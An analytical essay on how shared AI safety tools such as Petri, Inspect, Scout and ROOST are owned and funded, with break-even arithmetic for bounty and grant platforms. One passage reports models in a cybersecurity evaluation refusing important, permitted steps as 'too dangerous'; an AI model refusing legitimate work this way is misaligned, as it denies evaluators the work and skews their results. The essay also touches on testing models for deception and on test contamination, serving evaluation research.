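Anthropic announced Petri's transfer on 7 May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *AI Safety Verified* (2026). Anthropic said this would help Petri stay independent of any AI laboratory, so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". It compared the transfer to its earlier gift to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

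The reasoning is partly sound. If Petri had scored Claude higher for honesty than a competitor's model while Anthropic controlled the tool, the competitor could have objected that Anthropic picked the situations and wrote the scoring rules. Meridian Labs now makes those choices, so the objection is weaker, though many of the situations and rules date from Anthropic's time.

Anthropic didn't say whether it gave Meridian any money with the code, which Meridian now has to maintain. Petri 3.0, released with the transfer, can break programs written for version 2.0, so users may need help for some time. If Anthropic paid for that help, Meridian would depend partly on a company whose models Petri tests. Otherwise, Meridian had to find the money elsewhere.

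### Meridian Labs

JJ Allaire, the founder of Meridian Labs, earlier founded RStudio (now Posit), which makes tools for statisticians. He developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). By April 2026 he was working for both AISI and Meridian, according to the affiliations in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which also lists Charles Teague and Eric Patey at Meridian.

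It is unclear who else works at Meridian, who sits on its board, who funds it, and whether AISI pays for its work on Inspect. Epoch AI, the research organisation that worked with METR on MirrorCode, is much easier to assess. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the donor, date and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Readers can therefore consider how much Epoch relies on that donor when they judge its work.

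Meridian's software is easier to trace than its funding. Inspect's code is in the UK government's GitHub account, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and Petri's is in Meridian's. Meridian also makes Scout, which searches the records of AI tests for signs that something went wrong, and Petri Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

Dubois and colleagues show why a tool like Scout is useful. They gave models 40 cybersecurity problems, ten times each, and got surprisingly low scores. They read some of the records and found that the models had refused to carry out important steps, sometimes because the steps were "too dangerous". Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models word them differently, so they needed a scanner that uses a language model to read the records. Without this check, someone could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of skill.

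The paper's contributors include staff from CAISI, METR and RAND. All three organisations used Inspect Evals, but Arcadia did not name them as funders. Writing a guide to Scout is a contribution, and probably easier for a research organisation to approve than a payment, but it doesn't pay anyone to fix Scout when it breaks.

One organisation can run several tools more cheaply than several organisations can. Suppose a nonprofit spends $150,000 a year on administration, such as management, accounts and legal advice, and $300,000 on engineers for each tool. If it runs one tool, administration takes a third of its budget. If it runs eight, administration might cost twice as much but would take only 11 per cent of the budget. The tools can also share code. Petri runs on Inspect, so improvements to how Inspect connects to models can help Petri.

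The saving comes with a risk, because trouble at Meridian would affect all its tools at once. Much of the work also seems to depend on Allaire. The package registry PyPI lists 15 projects under his account, including Inspect, Inspect Evals, Scout and two add-ons for Petri. Other people may also have access to those projects. Meridian Labs releases Petri through an automated process in its own GitHub account, which should keep working if one person leaves, but Allaire's knowledge of the software would be harder to replace.

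Outsiders do some of the work around Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists add-ons from Meridian, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and an individual programmer. Anthony Duong, who worked on Inspect for seven months, mostly unpaid, also wrote a package for running tests on rented computers. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, he says Meridian based part of its own package on it. Meridian therefore gained from work that a regrantor and Duong himself had paid for.

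### ROOST: several companies and a four-year budget

Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and other backers launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as a founding partner.

ROOST's tools mostly concern what people post online, not whether an AI model deceives its users or escapes its controls. It planned to start with child safety and offer tools to find, review and report images of child sexual abuse, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*. Some of the tools use AI, and AI developers can use them too, but they don't replace a harness or an interpretability library. ROOST is useful here mainly as an example of how companies can pay for shared safety software.

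Small and large websites both need to detect illegal images, and neither gains much by keeping its method secret from the other. Sharing the software is cheaper than writing it twice. ROOST also promised engineers to help organisations install its tools, which matters for small companies with no safety staff. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* welcomed the project partly because large platforms had been cutting back on safety work.

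The $27 million was for ROOST's first four years, or about $6.75 million a year. In *Launching ROOST*, François puts the initial funding at $28 million. The lower figure is nearly 14 times what the full Inspect Evals team would have cost. With that much money and a four-year plan, ROOST can offer people stable jobs, which Meyer could not do on two-month grants for TransformerLens.

The companies supply engineering expertise as well as money. This probably makes the tools more practical, since Discord and Roblox know what their own moderators need. It also gives the companies strong influence over which tools get priority. A researcher who wants a tool that mainly benefits small nonprofits might find it harder to get ROOST's attention.

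If four backers each paid a quarter of the budget, losing one would cost ROOST about $1.7 million a year. ROOST could probably survive that by cutting some projects, although it might also lose that backer's engineers. It could face a larger problem in early 2029, when the first four years end. If all the original commitments run out then, ROOST will have to persuade most of its backers to renew at once, and each may wait to see what the others do.

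### EleutherAI's harness: one small award

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group known for making open language models. For a multiple-choice question, its evaluation harness can work out which answer a model gives the highest probability. This is easy with a model anyone can download, but many companies don't provide these probabilities through their paid services.

The clearest record of outside money for this software comes from Mozilla Foundation (2023), which gave up to $50,000 to each of eight open-source AI auditing projects. One was called Evaluation Harness, but Mozilla listed it under Big Science, an international research collaboration, rather than EleutherAI. Big Science had its own version of EleutherAI's harness, which the award may have funded.

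Mozilla hoped to make the projects "sustainable in the long run", but $50,000 would fund the $150,000-a-year tool in the invented example for only four months. The team also planned to spend its time adding human judgements of summaries in several languages, so that researchers could test multilingual models. This new work is a reasonable use of a one-off award, but it also gives the maintainers more data to look after once the money runs out.

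It is unclear who pays for the harness now. A research group can maintain such a tool cheaply if its own researchers need it every week, because they will fix many of the faults that get in their way, and outside users benefit from those fixes. But the group has much less reason to fix a fault that affects only outsiders, and it may lose interest in the tool when it moves on to other research.

### METR's $17 million and Vivaria

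METR, which has far more money, has paid for tools from its research budget. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* says about $17 million of this would support METR's own work. METR's task bounties and its payments to people for timing the tasks came to a little over $250,000, or about 1.5 per cent of the $17 million.

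The donors were paying for better ways to test AI agents, which required software, so METR's engineers could work on Vivaria, its evaluation harness, without raising separate money for it. Users outside METR got Vivaria for free but had no say in METR's plans.

METR's later switch to Inspect was probably good for the field, because METR and AISI can now improve the same harness and share tests without converting them. It was less good for anyone who had built on Vivaria, which lost its main user. A research organisation has no duty to maintain a tool for others, and its donors are unlikely to want it to spend their money on a harness it no longer uses.

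The table compares METR's arrangement with the three nonprofit tools.

| Tool | Who pays | Who decides | What shares the administration | If one backer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Unclear | Meridian Labs, working with AISI's Red Team | Scout, Petri Bloom and other tools built on Inspect | Depends on funders who are not known; losing AISI would mean losing expertise |
| ROOST's tools | Technology companies and philanthropies | ROOST, probably with much influence from its companies | A set of online-safety tools | Others could carry on with less money and fewer engineers |
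| EleutherAI's harness | Unclear; Mozilla's 2023 award supported related work | EleutherAI | EleutherAI's research projects | Researchers would have to fit upkeep around other work |
| Vivaria | METR's research budget | METR | METR's research | METR could cut the work or change tools, as it did |

ROOST has the safest funding of the four for the next few years, but Petri is the most relevant to AI safety. Before treating Petri's future as secure, a donor considering Meridian should ask who funds it and how much each funder gives.

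### What a nonprofit owner can't provide

Moving Petri to Meridian took the code out of Anthropic's control, but Meridian still depends on AI companies for access to the commercial models it tests with Petri. The documentation warns that a company may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and Petri's tests involve sending them. A laboratory testing its own model doesn't have this problem.

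Companies can also make some tests impossible without meaning to. Petri's auditor can write part of the tested model's reply and see how the model continues, a method called prefilling. Meridian has turned this off by default because many leading models no longer support it. Petri's Dish add-on makes tests more realistic by using the actual product's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic has these for Claude, but an outside tester may have to ask for them.

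The judge model is another link to the laboratories. Meridian's examples use Claude models as both auditor and judge to test an OpenAI model. If Claude scored other Claude models more leniently, nonprofit ownership would not correct that bias. Users can choose a different judge, and a sensible check is to have models from two or three companies score the same conversations. If one judge gave Claude 2 for deception and a competitor 4, where higher is worse, but another gave both 3, the apparent difference between the two models would come from the choice of judge.

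Nonprofits and laboratories also hire from the same small group of people. Transluce, the nonprofit that makes Scout's rival Docent, told donors on Manifund that it regularly competes with top AI laboratories for staff and that its team includes people who had worked at Google DeepMind. Such people are better testers because they know how the laboratories work, but they may also have friends at the companies they test or hope to work there later.

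The shortage of rules makes these problems worse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. More testing should create demand for tools such as Petri, but no law enforces the promise, so the companies keep plenty of control over the terms.

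### Several backers and open code

One reply is that a nonprofit can take money from laboratories without depending on any of them. Meridian could publish a result that embarrassed a laboratory supplying 10 per cent of its budget and survive losing the money, but it would have to think hard before publishing if the laboratory supplied 60 per cent.

Having several backers helps less if they are all AI companies, because they share some interests. None of them would want to pay for a test that made every leading model look unsafe. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million, is funded by both AI developers and philanthropies. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. A common fund with its own review process is better than a direct payment from the company whose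 model is being tested, though the companies can still decide whether to give the fund more money.

Individual donors don't fully solve the problem either. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, may well be right that this is a sign insiders want more accountability, but those employees may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited.

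METR's Audacious money avoids this difficulty, since none of the donors named in its announcement is an AI company. But philanthropic money can also raise suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. A tool that needs the trust of both the companies and their critics would do better with a mixture of government, charitable and company money than with any one of them.

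Open code is the stronger half of the reply. Anyone can read Petri's seeds and scoring rules, and compare versions to see whether Meridian has quietly made a test easier. If Meridian became too close to a laboratory, other researchers could run their own version. They would need engineers to maintain it, which a government institute could manage much more easily than a student, but the possibility should still make Meridian more careful.

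The same openness lets AI companies train their models on the published seeds, on purpose or by accident. METR keeps most of its test tasks private for this reason. With Petri, testers can partly avoid this by writing their own seeds and keeping them secret while still using the shared software. Someone has to pay for these new seeds, and bounties like those METR and AISI offered for tasks might work well.

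Open code also limits the harm if a company buys the business behind a testing tool. The buyer can't take back versions already released under an open licence, but it can close later versions or move the engineers to its own products. Such a purchase is less likely with a nonprofit, which has no shareholders who could profit from a sale. A laboratory can still hire the nonprofit's best engineers and gain much of what it would have got by buying the organisation.

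## How much funding activity the field can support

Payments for shared safety tools range from about $13,000 for two months' work on TransformerLens to the $27 million that started ROOST. The table compares these payments with bounty and donation schemes from effective altruism and from open source more broadly.

| Case | Who paid | Sum | Length | What the money bought | Who bore the risk | Outcome |
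|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bountysource | Individuals and companies | $406,425 offered on GitHub issues opened in 2012–2017 | 2012–2023 | Features and fixes | Backers and developers | Developers fixed and collected on 43% of the issues studied; the owner later went bankrupt |
| Gratipay | Individuals and companies | $1.1 million | Five and a half years | General support | Recipients, whose gifts could stop at any time | Closed in 2017 |
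| curl's bounty | The Internet Bug Bounty, for years | Over $100,000 | Nearly seven years | Reports of security flaws | Researchers, and maintainers who read false reports | 87 confirmed flaws; ended because of false reports |
| EA Community Choice | An anonymous donor | $200,000 | One round in 2024 | Gifts and matching payments | Projects, which could not predict their share | Half of the 54 matched projects got less than $500 in matching |
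| METR's task bounty | METR | Over $100,000 | Closed to new work in November 2024 | Test tasks | Task authors | METR used at least some of the tasks in its research |
| TransformerBridge | Neel Nanda | $13,000 requested | Two months | A new way of loading models | Nanda for the money, Meyer for his later income | A working test version |
| Anthony Duong's grants | Marius Hobbhahn | $20,000 | Two months planned, seven worked | Improvements to Inspect | Duong | 56 merged pull requests |
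| Inspect Evals, autumn 2025 | AISI and Manifund's regrantors | £53,000 expected, plus $50,000 | Three months | Upkeep | Arcadia and its contractors | Met its funding target; a new maintainer by September 2026 |
| NDIF | US National Science Foundation | $9 million announced | Four years | A computing service, a library and training | Mostly the government | Funding runs until 2028 |
| ROOST | Technology companies and philanthropies | Over $27 million | Four years | Online-safety tools | The backers | Funding runs until about 2029 |

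In the AI safety cases, the private payers mostly used the tool or knew the person making it. Nanda's own projects stood to gain from the new TransformerLens, Hobbhahn's organisation builds its tests on Inspect, and METR bought tasks for its own experiments. These payers could judge the work, and few of them needed a marketplace, which mainly introduces buyers to people they don't know.

Projects with more money could also plan further ahead. Nanda's grant works out at $6,500 a month, and Duong's funding at less than $2,900 for each month he worked. Inspect Evals had about $41,000 a month in autumn 2025, while NDIF's award averages $187,500 a month and ROOST's budget about $560,000. An institution with a four-year budget can cover the cost of work that fails or overruns, whereas Duong went five months without pay.

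None of the bounties in the table bought ongoing maintenance, whereas AISI's contract did.

### How many people could use the tools, and how many could pay

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, in 67 active organisations, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. These figures are based on an informed guess for each organisation, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

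The technical figure may well be too low. One reader noted that the estimates for earlier years had risen since the previous edition, which suggested that earlier counts had missed people already in the field. The reader thought the true figure could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that the method had also changed. The old model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, while the new one assumes that it always had its present staff. This explains some of the increase, so 1,200 is better treated as an upper estimate than as a corrected figure.

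Only some of these people need any particular tool. The analysis lists three organisations that mainly do evaluations (METR, Apollo Research and AISI), with about 100 technical staff. It lists ten that mainly do interpretability, with 122 technical staff, 69 of them at two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire. Researchers elsewhere also use evaluation and interpretability tools, so these roughly 220 people are a low estimate of the market. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Adding 2,500 to the 1,200 researchers gives a high estimate of about 3,700 possible users, but few fellows are likely to pay for software.

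GitHub counts suggest that interest in Inspect is growing fast. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 1,281 stars (bookmarks) and 286 forks (copies of the code, often made to propose a change) for the project. By June 2026, Good First Issue, a website for new contributors, listed it with 2,170 stars and 550 forks.

Inspect Evals had 307 stars and 208 forks in December 2025, according to Good First Issue. It had many more forks per star than Inspect, probably because many volunteers had written tests for it. Neither figure counts users, since people can star a project they never run, and a whole institute can use one without starring it. The claim that more than 500 public repositories relied on TransformerLens is closer to a measure of use, but it comes from a supporter's comment, and there seems to be no similar figure for Inspect.

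There are far fewer payers than users, because an employer would normally pay for all its staff. Some of the 67 technical organisations are a single professor's research group, and a few are one person.

The Open Source Pledge's minimum of $2,000 a year per developer gives a rough idea of what employers might contribute. If every employer paid that for each technical researcher, the field would raise $1.2 million from 600 people or $2.4 million from 1,200. The 222 specialists would account for about $444,000. These figures are generous because they assume every employer pays, whereas the pledge has only 37 members in the whole software industry.

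### What a platform would need to handle

A platform that lives on a percentage fee covers its costs when

V = C / f

where V is the money it handles in a year, C is its yearly running cost and f is its fee. With three staff at $150,000 each and a 10 per cent fee, V is $450,000 / 0.10, or $4.5 million. This is nearly twice the $2.4 million that 1,200 researchers' employers would pay at the pledge's rate. A 10 per cent fee on METR's $100,000 of bounties would have brought in $10,000, enough to employ one of the three for less than a month.

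The table shows the volume needed with other fees and numbers of staff.

| Staff and yearly cost (assumed) | 5% fee | 10% fee | 15% fee | 20% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-time, $75,000 | $1.5 million | $750,000 | $500,000 | $375,000 |
| One full-time, $150,000 | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1 million | $750,000 |
| Three full-time, $450,000 | $9 million | $4.5 million | $3 million | $2.25 million |
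| Six full-time, $900,000 | $18 million | $9 million | $6 million | $4.5 million |

The $150,000 per person has to cover pay, payroll taxes and a share of the legal, accounting and computing bills. That is probably too little for a business that holds other people's money. The table also assumes that somebody else pays the card charges. If card charges of 3 per cent of each payment came out of a 10 per cent fee, the business would have to handle $6.4 million a year to support three staff, instead of $4.5 million.

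Funding one person from a 20 per cent fee would take $750,000 in payments, which looks much more achievable. But a company can already pay a maintainer through GitHub for a fee of 6 per cent or less, so it would want something extra for 20 per cent, such as an expert check of the work. Checking takes staff time, which raises the cost again.

The size of each payment matters too, because the fee has to pay for staff to confirm the claim, send the money and answer any complaint. Staff time costs about $72 an hour, at $150,000 for a 2,080-hour year. A 10 per cent fee on $3,000, METR's base price for a ten-hour task, pays for about four hours. The same fee on a $30 bounty, typical of Bountysource, pays for two and a half minutes.

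To handle $4.5 million a year, the platform would need 1,500 tasks at $3,000 each or 150,000 bounties at $30 each. For comparison, METR's full HCAST collection contains 189 tasks.

Waiting for the field to grow would be expensive. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth in technical staff at 21 per cent a year. If a platform with three staff handled $1.2 million in its first year, and its volume then grew at that rate while its costs stayed fixed, it would lose $330,000 in the first year and break even in the eighth, after total losses of about $1.55 million. The assumed first-year volume is already twelve times METR's bounty spending.

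### Plenty of money and few grantmakers

Large funders could easily cover sums like these. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, expects to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donors. Its published AI safety grants for 2025 totaled about $400 million. Rough estimates for 2026 are $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

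Some of the estimates are close to guesses (Longview's is a half-year figure doubled), and the same money can be counted under two funders. But the full Inspect Evals team would have cost about $490,000 a year, roughly 0.05 per cent of Coefficient's expected AI budget.

Coefficient made 226 published AI safety grants in 2025, averaging nearly $1.8 million. A few very large grants probably raise that average, but a maintainer asking for $30,000 would still be requesting about one-sixtieth of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million in 89 grants, an average of $390,000. Manifund's 234 grants averaged about $26,000.

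Coefficient Giving blames a shortage of grantmakers for much of the delay in its spending. In a May 2026 recruitment post, it said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The organisation had closed one call for proposals so that its staff could look for founders to start new projects, which takes much more time per dollar than answering applications.

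If this is right, small requests are at a disadvantage. Over a working year of 1,920 hours, $30 million is about $15,600 an hour. At that rate, a grantmaker can justify spending just under two hours on a $30,000 request, including the paperwork. At $100 million a year, the limit is about 35 minutes. If a proper assessment takes ten hours, the grantmaker could have awarded $156,000 in the same time, even at the $30 million rate. A funder could therefore turn down a useful library simply because assessing it would take too long.

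The $30 million figure deserves some caution because it comes from an advertisement for the job. Dividing $1 billion among Coefficient's roughly 70 AI safety staff gives about $14 million each, though some of them presumably manage or support the grantmakers.

A commenter on the post was also puzzled that money could go unspent when he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to assess projects, and that they move millions of dollars based on common-sense judgements.

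In its reply, Coefficient gave four reasons why it might not fill a good organisation's funding gap. The organisation might want money from other sources, or the extra work might not meet Coefficient's standard for value. Coefficient might have made the organisation a grant recently and lack the time to look again, or the organisation might still be in Coefficient's queue.

Only the last two reasons are about staff time. If Coefficient thinks maintaining a small library is worth less than its other options, having more grantmakers won't help the library. Applicants often get a refusal without an explanation, or no answer, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether staff time was the reason.

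Arkose, a small group that tried to draw professionals into AI safety, held introductory calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. In its closing announcement, Arkose said it had applied to all the major funders of such work and received "little to no feedback". The funders may have had good reasons to refuse, but Arkose couldn't tell what to change.

Maintainers could get around the problem by combining their requests. If the maintainers of ten tools applied together for $300,000, a grantmaker who moves $30 million a year could justify spending about 19 hours on the application. Someone would then have to decide how to divide the money and keep checking whether the tools were still worth supporting, which a specialist intermediary could do.

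### AI Safety Impact Markets and GiveWiki

Dawn Drescher's AI Safety Impact Markets tried to get donors to do this kind of judging for one another. The site took that name in July 2023 and became GiveWiki in October, according to Drescher's *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact*. Donors recorded their past gifts on the site, and evaluators later rated what the projects had achieved. Donors scored higher for giving early, giving a lot and choosing projects that evaluators rated well. The site then ranked projects by how much support they had from high-scoring donors.

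Suppose an engineer gives $500 to an unknown library in January, and someone else gives it $500 in June, after 20 other people have donated. If the evaluators later rate the library highly, the engineer's score rises more than the later donor's, and her next gift has more influence on the site's recommendations. People with money but no time to research projects could then follow her choices.

The sums stayed small. In May 2023, donors had expressed interest in using the site to direct $250,000. By the end of October, the site had about 50 donors with combined budgets of $614,401, according to GiveWiki, and two weeks later the total was about $700,000.

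People had entered these budgets in a form, and the money did not pass through the site. GiveWiki told users that recording their gifts might redirect probably less than 10 per cent of the total. Even $70,000, a tenth of the final figure, would have given its 106 listed projects an average of $660. A 10 per cent fee on the $70,000 would have earned $7,000.

GiveWiki also had too few people to do the judging. Only 14 users were trying to influence its recommendations. The full donor ranking had 92 entries, but Drescher noted that the top three were large funders whose public grants she had imported.

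GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* describes the 2023 evaluation, for which the organisers recruited about ten evaluators to score papers, talks and events. Only two items received more than two scores. With so few scores, an item could rank first because one evaluator loved it, so the organisers used the evaluators' overall ratings of each project instead.

GiveWiki reopened to other causes in April 2024, but whether it still operates is unclear. It had also hoped to create a market in which investors fund projects early and later sell their share of the credit to large funders.

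Manifund started with a similar aim. In such a market, an investor might pay $30,000 for work on a harness in return for the prize a funder has promised if the work turns out well. An investor who estimates a 40 per cent chance of winning needs a prize of at least $75,000 to make the investment worthwhile. The funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, but still has to judge the results and pay more for each success.

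Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* reports that its small trials "didn't pan out" because at that scale the benefits didn't justify the complexity. After the first investments, the organisers had nothing to do for about six months, until the projects had results to evaluate. They used the time to start regranting, which became a large part of Manifund's work.

Manifund still thinks such markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and that AI may make projects cheaper to value. But it now suggests a simpler route, in which founders set up companies that can sell shares to early backers and take payments from large funders. That could suit a business selling evaluation services, but it would be harder for a free library with nothing to sell.

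### A proposal for small research prizes

Another proposal, from the effective altruism community, was a website offering prizes under $10,000 for research, such as a literature review or a mathematical result. These "inducement prizes" work like bounties. At the time, people in the community were offering such rewards in a private Facebook group, where a buyer could refuse to pay.

On the new site, the buyer would have to put the money in escrow and name an arbitrator. Arbitrators could bid for the work and charge a fee. This should encourage buyers to write clear conditions. Escrow would assure researchers that the money existed, and it would also have protected Bountysource's users.

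One reader asked how big the market was, what the site would cost to build and what fee it would need to charge. The proposal's author did not know the size of the market but had just posted that question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Another reader warned that people often build coordination platforms that nobody uses. The idea does not seem to have led to a working site, so there is no funding volume to compare with GiveWiki's.

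Arbitration alone could make small prizes expensive. If an arbitrator charges $72 an hour and needs five hours to read a literature review and check it for missing work, the bill is $360. That is 12 per cent of a $3,000 prize and 72 per cent of a $500 one. A buyer who knows the subject could check the review personally, and so would have less need for the arbitrator.

Prizes also leave the researcher without income during the work. When someone later suggested bounties for AI safety research, a researcher replied that they couldn't work unpaid for nine months in the hope of £60,000, because failure would leave them broke. They said they could do the same work on a grant of about £40,000 a year with a likely £20,000 bounty at the end. But the grant would require a funder to assess the applicant before the work started, which prizes were supposed to avoid.

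### Whether the small market matters

The break-even figures suggest that a separate business funded by fees from safety tools would struggle to cover its costs. A general platform would have much less difficulty because it spreads its fixed costs over other work. Open Source Collective took in $12.6 million in 2024, nearly three times the $4.5 million needed to support three staff, because it serves every kind of open-source software.

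Suppose a general bounty platform handled 20 tool bounties of $3,000 in a year. A 10 per cent fee would bring in $6,000, enough for about four hours of staff time on each bounty. A specialist platform would earn the same but would have to pay its staff for the whole year. The general platform's staff probably couldn't tell whether a new adapter for TransformerLens was any good, so the buyer would still need to pay a maintainer to check it.

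Donors could also cover a specialist platform's losses. An opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the Quiet Collapse of a Crowdfunding Platform Should Alarm Philanthropy*, says funders often overlook this option and criticises grantmakers for supporting individual campaigns but not the nonprofit platforms that carry them. For a funder with $1 billion to give, $450,000 a year is a minor expense.

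But if the platform distributed $1.2 million a year, the $450,000 subsidy would add 37.5 cents to the cost of each dollar it passed on. The same amount would pay the full Inspect Evals team for about 11 months.

The subsidy looks better if the platform saves grantmakers' time, but it would probably save Coefficient few hours. Distributing $1.2 million in grants of $30,000 means assessing 40 requests, which takes 400 hours at ten hours each. By Coefficient's lower estimate, one of its grantmakers could award $6.25 million in that time. But Coefficient would probably have rejected most of those requests quickly, so the donor would mainly be paying for 40 small grants that might not otherwise be made.

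A regrantor could make the same grants far more cheaply. Someone working half-time on a $1.2 million budget would cost $75,000, about 6 per cent of the budget, and could pay out the grants through Manifund. The grants would stop if that person left, but paying two half-time regrantors would reduce that risk and still cost a third of the $450,000.

For evaluation tools, direct contracts with a few large users may be enough. Nearly everyone at organisations that specialise in evaluations works at METR, Apollo Research or AISI, and staff there already know who maintains Inspect and Inspect Evals. If a group of buyers funded the $490,000 team through a platform charging 10 per cent, they would pay an extra $49,000, largely to find maintainers they could already identify. They would still have to agree on how to split the cost.

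Interpretability libraries have fewer obvious buyers. Anthropic and Goodfire could afford one, but they can also write software for their own models and may not need the public version. The other eight organisations in that category have 53 staff among them, and none has more than 15. If those eight alone funded a library costing $150,000 a year, they would pay about $2,800 per staff member each year for that one tool.
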